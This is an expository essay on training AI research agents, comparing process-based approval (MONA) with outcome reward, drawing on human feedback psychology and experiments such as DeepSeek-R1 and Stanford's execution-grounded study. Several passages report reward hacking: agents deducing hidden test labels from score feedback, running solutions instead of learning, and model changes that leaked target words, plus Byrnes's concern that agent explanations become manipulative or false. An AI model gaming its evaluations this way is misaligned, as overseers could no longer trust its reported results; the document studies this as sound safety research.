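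Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example is less damaging than it sounds. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move, and when he came back he thought about it at length rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it once they saw it. Modern Go programs rate the move as correct, though they don't rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves that way.

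A human judge might still not have taught AlphaGo the move. To reinforce it, the judge would have to score it above the alternatives, and the commentators were still somewhat sceptical. An average score from a puzzled judge would not make the move more likely, and would make it less likely if a familiar move scored higher. Filan thinks a strong amateur would not have rated the move highly but a top professional might have. Lindner suggests having a team of experts debate it. He accepts that approval would miss some exceptionally good moves, but thinks an agent trained this way could still become much better than people.

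Filan thinks the opening moves of AlphaGo-style programs illustrate the problem better. Some contradicted what players believed about openings, and players could not tell why these moves were good until they saw the program answer the best replies they could find. Even so, looking about ten moves ahead was often enough, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

A strong player of a game like chess can look ahead ten moves by thinking, but a researcher often has to run an experiment to see where an idea leads. A pilot study can give a judge some of that evidence in advance. Even a judge who must score the main study without seeing its results can read the pilot's result first. For example, a judge who doubts that a small model can be grown into a large one could change their mind after seeing the method work at a small scale. But the judge first has to approve the pilot, and some ideas work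 only at full scale.

Filan also proposes an experiment that would measure the ceiling directly. A developer would take a Go program about as good as a strong amateur, use its evaluations as the only reward for training a new program, and see how much better than the original the new program became. The result would be evidence about judges in general, although research ideas are harder to evaluate than Go positions.

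The third premise is false as an absolute claim, because an agent can produce better ideas than its judge could and can keep good preferences where the judge is neutral. But the premise holds when the judge consistently scores a good kind of idea below a worse one, because training will then steer the agent away from the good kind.

### Byrnes's three handicaps

Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic, arguing in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that an agent trained on approval of each step might do much worse than its judge alone. To show how strange such an agent's motives would be, he describes an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then read the email and decide whether sending it would have been right. This employee cares how the email looks but not what happens after someone receives it.

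Byrnes describes three handicaps that would follow:

- **Missing context.** An agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This may be an excellent question, but only someone who knows the project well can tell. The agent isn't trying to build a good aeroplane, so the judge would have to pick this question out of perhaps a million similar ones. That could mean redoing much of the project.
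- **Undervalued information.** An agent proposes to spend $225 on an official laser safety standard because it is unsure of a legal limit. It may really be unsure, or it may know the answer already and have learned that such requests score well. The judge can't tell which.
- **Moves that people can't understand.** The agent won't act on reasons that the judge cannot follow, even if they are good ones. Byrnes's example is again move 37.

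An agent could try to overcome all three by explaining itself. Byrnes expects that training would encourage such explanations, but that they would gradually become manipulative, and even false where the judge couldn't check them.

He thinks that approving each step may not hold back today's systems, which are not very good at figuring things out, and may even help them. He expects it to become a large disadvantage only for much more capable systems. He also worries that his objections have good answers that he didn't try hard enough to find. The existing experiments don't settle this. According to Lindner, agents trained with MONA wrote better programs than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks where the ordinary reward was flawed, which gave approval an advantage.

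Byrnes's arguments are about approval of single steps. A results-blind reward can instead cover a whole study, which makes the first two handicaps much smaller. Suppose the supplier's answer shows that the bolts would fail in the cold, and the agent chooses different ones. The finished design is better and scores higher, even if the judge wouldn't have recognised the value of the question in advance. Likewise, if the agent was unsure about the laser limit, buying the standard prevents a mistake that would have lost it marks. If it already knew the limit, the purchase gains it nothing, so the judge can score the study without knowing what the agent was thinking.

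The third handicap shrinks less. If an agent calibrates an instrument in a way that nobody understands, the judge can still check that the readings match known values. The judge may have no such check for an idea that nobody understands, because the only evidence for it may be a favourable finding, and a results-blind reward gives no credit for that.

Scoring whole studies also removes some of MONA's protection. MONA rewards single steps so that an agent has no reason to act early on to earn undeserved reward later, such as by writing easy tests for its own program. Lindner describes the number of steps that training covers as a way to trade safety against performance. An agent scored on a whole study could again benefit from choosing easy checks at the start, so the judge would have to examine how it chose them.

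Even a judge who scores a whole study does so before seeing what it leads to. An experiment may be worth doing mainly because it makes three later ones possible, and the judge has to anticipate this to give it proper credit. Scoring whole studies therefore has the same handicaps as scoring single steps, but on a larger scale.

### Feedback without reward for success

An agent can read its results and respond to them as it works, so the premise that nothing else supplies the missing information is false as stated. Silver and Sutton themselves count this as learning from experience. They write that an agent may adapt by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or by responding to feedback within its current context.

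The difficulty is making the lessons last. Silver and Sutton point out that language models typically carry little or no information from one episode to the next. An agent could save notes for its next project, but it would have to find the relevant ones and apply them to ideas that may look quite different. Changing the agent's weights could give it a more general sense of which ideas tend to work.

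Training an agent to predict results can change its weights without outcome reward. Silver and Sutton describe training a "world model" to forecast the consequences of an agent's actions and correcting it when the forecasts are wrong. Suppose a research agent gives a new method a 60% chance of beating the baseline. Training can lower its forecasts for similar methods if the method fails, and raise them if it succeeds. If this changes only the forecasts, and not the behaviour that produced the result, the agent has no added reason to make the method look successful.

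So the four premises show at most that a research agent needs feedback on which ideas succeed, not that this feedback has to be a reward for success.

Learning to predict results may still not be enough, because the agent also has to use its forecasts when it chooses what to study. Suppose it learns that growing a small model into a large one often saves computing, but its judge always prefers training from scratch. The agent will get more reward by proposing what the judge prefers, which could teach it to ignore what it has learned. A developer could instead ask the agent for its forecasts and use them to choose the studies.

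## How people learn from success and failure in uncertain work

The case for rewarding agents whose ideas work draws on a familiar picture of how people become good researchers. A student tries many ideas, finds that most fail and gradually learns to choose better ones. This picture combines seeing whether an idea worked with being rewarded if it did. Psychologists and economists have studied both, though mostly with forecasters, clinicians and laboratory volunteers.

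### When experience produces good judgement

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that help predict what happens next. The person also needs the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition is often excellent.

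Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and interviewers later identified the signs they were using, including some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since the price already reflects any public information that would help. People can't tell how accurate their judgments are from how confident they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and he still felt sure about each new one even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

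The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. As Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises it, feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment, and absent or biased in a wicked one. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted.

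Hogarth and two colleagues later described the distinction more generally, in a 2015 abstract quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). They compared the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learned, and called the environment kind if the two matched closely.

### How kind research is, field by field

Mathematics looks like a fairly kind learning environment, because other mathematicians can check a proof. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, listed mathematicians, physicists and astronomers as having real expertise, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists as lacking it. But professionals are usually expert at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Similarly, a mathematician could be very good at spotting errors in a proof and much worse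 at guessing which conjecture is worth three years of work.

Machine learning researchers get quick feedback, since a small experiment can finish within hours. But they face the mismatch that Hogarth describes, because they learn from small models which ideas work, then apply those lessons to large ones, where some of the ideas stop working.

In psychology, results are noisier, and the published record is misleading because journals publish mostly positive results. A young psychologist who learns from journals rarely reads about ideas that failed. Drug research is slower still, and a researcher may wait years for a clinical trial and see only a few ideas through to the end.

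Experience does not reliably teach even the more technical parts of research. In a 1971 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked expert methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments needed. The experts' intuitive answers were poor, although they knew the relevant rules. The remedy was to calculate the number instead of guessing, and a judge can require that calculation without seeing any results.

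There is also a problem of numbers. Suppose one kind of idea works 50% of the time and another works 30% of the time. To see this difference at twice its standard error, a researcher would need about

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) × (2 / 0.2)² = 46

ideas of each kind. The researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues had published about 15 papers each. Few people could learn a difference like this from their own successes and failures alone. They do get more from a project than a single verdict, because they see where it went wrong and what happened in the pilots. They also hear about other people's projects and get advice from supervisors. If some researchers do have good taste, much of it probably comes from these sources.

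### When seeing the right answer makes people worse

Psychologists have studied learning from noisy outcomes since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sees one or more cues, predicts a quantity that depends on them with some random variation, and then sees the correct value. This repeats over many trials. A simplified version of the formula that researchers use to analyse the predictions is

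r = G × P × C

where r is the correlation between the predictions and the correct values, G is how well the person's way of weighing the cues matches the best way, P is how predictable the quantity is, and C is how consistently the person applies their own rule.

Consistency matters a great deal. Suppose P is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.95, so r is 0.68. If the person starts changing their rule a little after every miss and C falls to 0.7, r falls to 0.50, even though they understand the task as well as before. A miss in a predictable task means something is wrong with the rule, but in a noisy task even the best rule misses often, so someone who keeps trying to fix it will do worse.

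Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in 1973 that outcome feedback could harm learning in uncertain tasks. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) describes a later experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a rule that was right 70% of the time. People with an incentive to be accurate were more willing to abandon the rule, and did worse than people with no incentive.

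People can also improve without seeing any outcomes. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein recount, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It applied the clinician's own rule consistently and used no information about the correct diagnoses.

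A different remedy is to explain the task. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed research on this in 1989 and separated three kinds of explanation: how the cues relate to the answer, how the person has been using the cues, and how well the person's judgements fit the task. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues tested the three separately in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues followed this up with 323 undergraduates in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, which describes the earlier result as showing that information about the task is the necessary part. Adelman (1981) found that explanatory feedback beat outcome feedback even when the task was perfectly predictable, provided that the task's wording gave no clue to how the task worked.

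These findings do not extend to every task. Castellan (1972) gave 972 people various kinds of extra feedback on a task with yes-or-no cues and outcomes. In tasks of this type, additional information has often failed to improve performance or has made it worse. Across studies of feedback in general, Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 measured effects and found that feedback improved performance moderately on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it.

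The laboratory work gives some support for scoring research agents on their process. A judge who explains that a comparison needs more runs gives the agent information about the task, which is more useful than a bare 0 for failure. But the experimenters could explain their tasks because they had designed them. Nobody can tell a research agent whether a new idea, such as growing a small model into a large one to save compute, will work until someone has tried it.

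### Paying people for results they can already see

Most of these experiments vary what people see. Hogarth and colleagues also varied whether people were paid for it. In their first experiment, 121 volunteers saw a number on a screen and chose a response between 1 and 1,000. The best response rose by 20 for each unit of the number, with a little noise. After each choice, the computer showed a score of

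500 − a × (error)²

where a larger a means a harsher penalty. Everyone saw their scores, but only half were paid for them, at one cent for each point by which their average exceeded zero. The table shows accuracy over two rounds of 30 trials, measured as 500 minus the average error so that the three levels of harshness are comparable.

| Scoring | Value of a | Not paid for score | Paid for score |
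|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.01 | 289 | 359 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 356 | 351 |
| Harsh | 0.50 | 319 | 301 |

Pay clearly helped under lenient scoring. The small differences in the other two rows could easily be chance. Under harsh scoring, an error of 50 gave a score of −750, and only 5% of people averaged above zero in the second round. In that round, they also applied their strategies less consistently than people under lenient scoring did, as one would expect if they were switching strategies more often to look for a better one.

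All six groups improved from the first round to the second, by an average of 64 points whether or not they were paid. Pay affected how well some people did, but there is no sign that it affected how much they learned between rounds. The task was short and simple, and a few dollars is a weak incentive, so this is only modest evidence about a career in research.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. Forecasters estimated the probability of events such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same 90-minute training, and the team then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on the quality of their process, or on both equally. All of them learned how the questions turned out.

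The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. When the team averaged the forecasts within each group, the accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a question with two possible answers, 0.28 is the score from always giving the right answer a probability of 63%, and 0.33 corresponds to 59%. The gap grew over time. But forecasters scored on process were better at sharing knowledge, and their explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts.

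This is the best human evidence that rewarding people for results adds something beyond showing them the results. But the groups also received different information about their accuracy. The accuracy group got a score whenever one of its questions was settled, about three times a month, while the process group got a breakdown only at the end of the season.

The process score was also rather crude. Half of it came from how often people updated their forecasts and the number of links they included, news stories they clicked on and longer comments they wrote. The team chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, so this half was a simple judge trained on results. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender of process scoring could always say they had tested a weak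 version of it.

*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that holding people accountable generally did not help on highly random tasks and sometimes worsened their performance.

The tournament also rewarded forecasters for accuracy rather than for an idea working. A forecaster who gave a missile test a 5% chance scored well if the test didn't happen. A research agent rewarded the same way would score well for correctly predicting that its own idea will fail. So the experiment supports using results to train an agent's forecasts, but it provides little evidence about rewarding the agent more when its results are favourable.

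### Scientists whose funder tolerated early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with others funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI gives its investigators a lot of freedom, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and specified in advance what the scientists should deliver, and a project that failed was less likely to be renewed.

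Because HHMI picks outstanding people, Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than with average NIH grantees. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records made them plausible HHMI appointees, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments. HHMI investigators published roughly 40% more papers than expected from this comparison, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and moved into new topics more often, both of which suggest that they were taking more risks.

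A small calculation shows why the timing of a review can have this effect. Suppose a scientist's usual method succeeds 60% of the time. A new method has a 20% chance of being a good one, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it never succeeds. The scientist tries the new method once and goes back to the old one if it fails. The chance of success on the first attempt is only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, but on each later attempt it is

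0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.6 ≈ 65%

A funder who reviews a scientist's first attempt would teach the scientist never to try new methods, while one who ignores the first attempt and reviews later ones would teach the scientist to try them.

HHMI still rewards success, but later, so the study doesn't test withholding reward for results. Both groups could also see how their experiments turned out. HHMI investigators had more freedom and generous funding as well, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. The weighting adjusts for differences in past records, but HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that those records didn't show. For research agents, the study is better evidence against rewarding each experiment separately than against rewarding results at all.

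### Where agents differ from people

People learn from results without anyone paying them to. They remember a failed experiment and may think about it for years. A research agent can read a result during a study, but the result changes its weights only if training uses it. The volunteers who improved without pay show that information about results was enough for learners who could retain it, but they don't show that an agent would improve under a reward that ignores results.

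Some human weaknesses should also matter less for agents. People react badly to harsh scores, but in group-relative training, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the harshness, so scoring with a = 0.01 or a = 0.5 would produce the same advantages. One unlucky failure might also make a person drop a good strategy, but it needn't have that effect on an agent, because a small policy update averages over many attempts.

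The biggest difference between people and research agents is the amount of practice. An agent trained on thousands of studies could learn distinctions that no human career is long enough to reveal. For example, it takes about 800 ideas of each kind to distinguish those that work 50% of the time from those that work 45% of the time. The limit on what people can learn from their own record may therefore not apply to agents, which is a reason to use results somewhere in their training.

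But extra practice helps only if the feedback is sound. A research agent runs the experiment that decides whether it was right, whereas forecasters in a tournament can't make a missile test happen. An agent that reports its best run is much like the typhoid doctor, because its own methods produce the result that seems to confirm its idea. Thousands of episodes would strengthen this habit unless someone else repeated the experiments.

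## Whether the gains from outcome reward in mathematics and code carry over to research

Another argument for outcome reward is that it has worked before. Language models became much better at mathematics and programming when developers rewarded them for correct answers and working programs. Research also takes long chains of reasoning and a lot of programming, so rewarding models for successful research should improve that too. The argument has two premises:

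1. Outcome reward gave models new abilities in mathematics and code.
2. Research results can serve as a reward in the same way as correct answers and passing tests.

If both are true, outcome reward would probably help a research agent. The agent might not need it, since another kind of reward might also work, but a developer who gave it up would lose a method with an excellent record.

### DeepSeek-R1

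The best-known early success is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a first version, R1-Zero, made by applying group-relative training to a pretrained model. A simple program checked the model's answers by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics and running tests on code. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

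During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps but dropped the idea for three reasons. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to determine, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek avoided using reward models to score R1-Zero's final answers for the same reason. A developer of research agents can't easily do the same,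 because very few research questions have answers that a simple program can check.

Models have since become strong at research tasks with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues list several on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of a model the size of GPT-2. Outcome reward was part of these systems' training, but the results don't show how much of the progress came from it.

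### Whether the training adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether outcome reward gives models new abilities. They compared models before and after such training by counting the problems each solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. This is ordinary accuracy when k is one, but when k is in the hundreds it shows which problems a model can solve at all.

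Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it solves 96% of the problems on average, compared with 50% for the trained model.

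In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with outcome reward solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for several sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1. On one benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from a set of school mathematics questions and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

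Later work has challenged this conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model failed however many attempts it had. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that trained models then keep their lead in mathematics. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly contradicts Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues had suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, so their finding is best read as a limit of the models they tested.

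Other results from 2025 seemed to show that the reward hardly needed to depend on the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other families of models. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues used the model's own confidence as the reward and roughly matched ordinary outcome reward on mathematics.

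Both findings look weaker now. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) showed that several papers of this kind had understated how well their models did before training, which made the gains look larger. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen model the first 60% of each question from the test Shao and colleagues had used. The model completed more than half of them word for word, so it had probably seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewarding a model's own confidence helps early in training but eventually leaves the model worse than it started.

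The reward needs to be right, but much of its effect is to make existing abilities more reliable. This reliability is useful to a developer who needs to trust a single study. A developer who can run an agent a hundred times and recognise the best idea cares more about the range of things the agent can do, so training that narrows this range may do harm. If outcome reward mainly draws out what pretraining has taught, it can improve research judgement only when the model learned some during pretraining. Pretraining is less certain to have taught research judgement than mathematical ability, because published papers seldom describe the ideas that failed.

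### What makes a good outcome reward

Checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests is cheap and fast, and the result has little noise and is hard to fake. Research results are slower and more expensive to check, noisier, and easier to fake, though how much so depends on the problem.

The cost of an attempt matters because group-relative training needs many attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on single problems that a program could score, such as writing fast code for a graphics chip (GPU). Each run made 25,600 attempts and cost about $500. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents a task closer to everyday research: turning a raw pretrained model into one that is good at six kinds of work. The agents requested 255 full evaluations, and the project cost about $12,000. In the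 main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent spent more than $1,000 on model calls to write one paper, and GPUs cost extra. The table shows what a group of 64 attempts would cost based on these figures.

| One attempt | Wait for a score | Cost | Cost of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution to a single scored problem | Seconds to minutes | 2 cents | $1.25 |
| A newly trained model in Athanor | Often hours | $47 | $3,000 |
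| A paper on an open question | About six days | Over $1,000 | Over $64,000 |

Even a developer who can afford enough GPUs to run every attempt in a group at once has to finish one round of training before starting the next. At 25 minutes per attempt, 68 rounds take a little over a day, but at six days per attempt they would take more than a year.

Research results are also noisier than answers to math problems. Even a program's running time can be hard to measure. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their programs on three rented machines with the same type of chip, a different program was fastest on each. Zhou and colleagues add that a test of finite length can't reliably rank two models of similar ability, and that each test covers only part of the ability it is meant to measure.

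The biggest difference is that agents can fake success more easily in research, which gives them far more ways to do it. A wrong method seldom produces the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, and passing a full set of software tests by guesswork is almost impossible. Wen and colleagues hid the correct labels for the test data from their research agents, but let them submit predictions and receive a score. The agents worked out the labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a programming task, where the aim was to learn from a weaker model's judgements about whether solutions were correct, they ran the solutions instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed some of them, the agents found others.

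Some research problems have all four properties, or come close. For example, a faster program for a graphics chip takes few resources to test, and a developer can check that its output is right. Results can therefore serve as a reward in some research. The case for using them is weakest where a study is long, its finding is uncertain and the agent chooses how to measure success.

### Training a model on whether its ideas work

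A Stanford team tested outcome reward directly on research in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026). The team included Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who had earlier measured how far the scores of AI-generated ideas fell once people carried them out. In the 2026 study, the team automated the work of carrying out the ideas.

The system takes an idea written in ordinary English and returns a score. A language model first writes ten versions of the code changes needed to test the idea, with up to two rounds of corrections for any that can't be applied to the existing code. The system then runs the experiment on free GPUs, using the first version that can be applied. If the code crashes, the idea scores zero. On one of the two research problems, more than 90% of ideas from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet models ran successfully when the model that proposed the idea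 also wrote the code.

That problem was to improve the pretraining of a small language model with 124 million parameters. Each idea got 25 minutes of training on eight GPUs, and the reward was one divided by the final validation loss, a measure of prediction error on text kept out of training. The other problem was to improve the group-relative training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. There, each idea ran on one GPU, and the reward was the model's best accuracy on a validation set. Agents could propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture. In early trials on the pretraining problem, agents several times changed the architecture in ways that let the small model see the words it was supposed to predict. The team stopped this by writing a test that revealed one word at a time.

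The team then used these scores as the reward to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. Each round used 128 ideas for the pretraining problem and 256 for the mathematics problem. The team trained only this model and left the one that wrote the code unchanged.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pretraining problem. But the best reward in each round fluctuated without improving. On the pretraining problem, the model increasingly repeated two simple ideas: replacing one standard way of rescaling the network's internal values with another, and averaging the network's weights over training. These two made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 in the last.

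The model also spent less and less time thinking before it proposed an idea. Ideas that followed longer thinking were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short thinking. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, by contrast, grew longer because that helped it find correct answers.

The team tried three remedies on the mathematics problem: showing the model some earlier ideas and their results, rewarding longer output, and penalising ideas that resembled those of the previous round. The length reward kept the thinking long and the penalty kept ideas varied, but neither clearly improved results. The team stopped these runs early, so they are weak evidence that such remedies can't work.

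The expense was large for such a small problem. The 68 rounds of pretraining experiments used at most

68 × 128 × 8 × 25/60 ≈ 29,000 GPU-hours

and somewhat less in practice, because ideas that crashed stopped early. The four agents in Athanor used at most about 3,300 GPU-hours to train a model more than thirty times as large to a useful standard.

### Why the average rose and the best idea did not

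The team's reward design explains part of the result. On the pretraining problem, the unmodified program has a loss of 3.255, which would earn a reward of 0.307. The best idea the team found by another method reduced the loss to 3.141, which would earn 0.318. A crash earns nothing, so an idea that always runs but only matches the original program would earn more on average than the best idea if the best idea had more than a 3.5% chance of crashing.

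Group-relative training hardly corrects for this. Suppose 63% of ideas in the first round match the original program and the rest crash, which gives the observed average of 0.194. A crash then has an advantage of about −1.31, an idea that changes nothing has +0.76, and the excellent idea would have +0.84. Training therefore strongly discourages crashes but barely favors the excellent idea over one that changes nothing.

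The average rewards fit this explanation. Even at the end of training, the average was 0.246, below what the original program would have earned. If working ideas did no better than the original on average, the rise from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean only that the share of ideas that ran had increased from 63% to 80%. The training may have taught the model to propose ideas that are easy to program without teaching it which ideas are good.

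This can't be the whole explanation, because on the mathematics problem good ideas received much higher rewards. The original method reached 48.0% accuracy and the best idea found by other means reached 69.4%, so an idea that good would be worth proposing even with a 30% chance of crashing. But the best reward didn't improve there either. Perhaps Qwen3-30B almost never proposed such an idea, and reinforcement learning can make a good idea more common only after the model has proposed it at least once. When the team sampled 50 ideas from a much larger Qwen model, the best reached only 50.2%.

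The team offers other possible explanations, including a weak code-writing model that failed on promising but complicated ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used this result to test how models choose the next step in a research project. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded from the high overall success rate that writing the code was a solved problem, and chose to change what the training rewards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B cited the lower success rate of complicated ideas and chose to improve the code-writing model, which the test lists as the original researchers' direction. The two diagnoses could both be right, since a better code-writing model would make ambitious ideas less risky and a different training objective would make the risk more worthwhile.

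The experiment shows that a simple version of outcome reward failed to teach research judgement on two problems. It used one fairly small model, and the ideas could not build on each other as they do in a real research project. Someone who thinks outcome reward is necessary can reasonably argue that R1-Zero would also have seemed to fail if DeepSeek had started with a model that almost never solved a problem.

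### Using results without changing the model

The same Stanford team also used results without training a model. In its evolutionary search, a model proposes a batch of ideas, the system runs them, and the model reads the results and proposes more. At first, half of the new ideas combine earlier ones that beat the original program. For the other half, the model sees a random selection of earlier ideas and has to propose something different. The share that builds on earlier successes grows over time.

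This worked much better. On the pretraining problem, the table compares the search by Claude 4.5 Opus with the reinforcement learning.

| | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Model that proposes ideas | Qwen3-30B | Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Ideas tried | About 8,700 | 800 |
| Most GPU-hours this could take | 29,000 | 2,700 |
| Best idea over time | No clear improvement | Improved, to a loss of 3.141 |

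The best program the search found reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, down from the original's 35.9, but human experts in a public competition had already reached it in 2.1 minutes. On the mathematics problem, the search scored 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task, though that gain came largely from tuning settings.

The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning because Claude 4.5 Opus is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B. But the search also did better than sampling the same number of ideas from the same model, so reading results helped the model propose better ideas. Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving as the search went on, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. A stronger model can apparently learn more from the same results.

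Wen and colleagues at Anthropic went further by letting agents run their own experiments for days. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel and shared findings on a forum, for a combined 800 hours over five days at a cost of about $18,000. The agents chose how to work, and they had done worse in earlier trials when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. Given this freedom, they tested assumptions with small experiments before running a full one. When an idea failed, an agent could also read the training logs and fix a technical fault, whereas a search that used only the score might have dropped the idea.

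Their ideas transferred only partly. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly.

In both this project and Athanor, agents narrowed their range of ideas even though nobody was training them. Anthropic's agents soon converged on a few approaches when they had no assigned starting directions. Giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a better final result. In Athanor, all four agents chose the same public dataset within the first hour and later tried few alternatives. The repetition in the Stanford experiment may therefore come partly from language models' existing tendencies, although training with outcome reward clearly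 made it worse.

Wen and colleagues suggest that research judgement may matter less than people think. If good judgement just means choosing directions that turn out well, trying many directions might substitute for it. This is plausible when an agent costs $22 an hour and can get a score at any time, but much less so when a single attempt takes a week, because trying many directions is then impractical.

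None of these agents received reward for their research results while they worked, but Anthropic had already trained them. Their success shows that whatever they learned in that training carries over to research problems with a clear score, but not whether also rewarding them for research results would add anything.

### Training for the best result instead of the average

Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed what the training rewards. Their method, called TTT-Discover, trains a model while it works on a single problem, and aims for one excellent solution instead of a good average. In place of the average reward, it maximises

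J = log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts and β is a number that sets how much the best attempts count. Suppose a safe approach always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 on a tenth of attempts and 0 on the rest. The safe approach has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. But with β = 10, J is 5.0 for the safe approach and about 7.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risk. The method adjusts β as it goes, because too large a value makes training unstable and too small a value stops rewarding small improvements.

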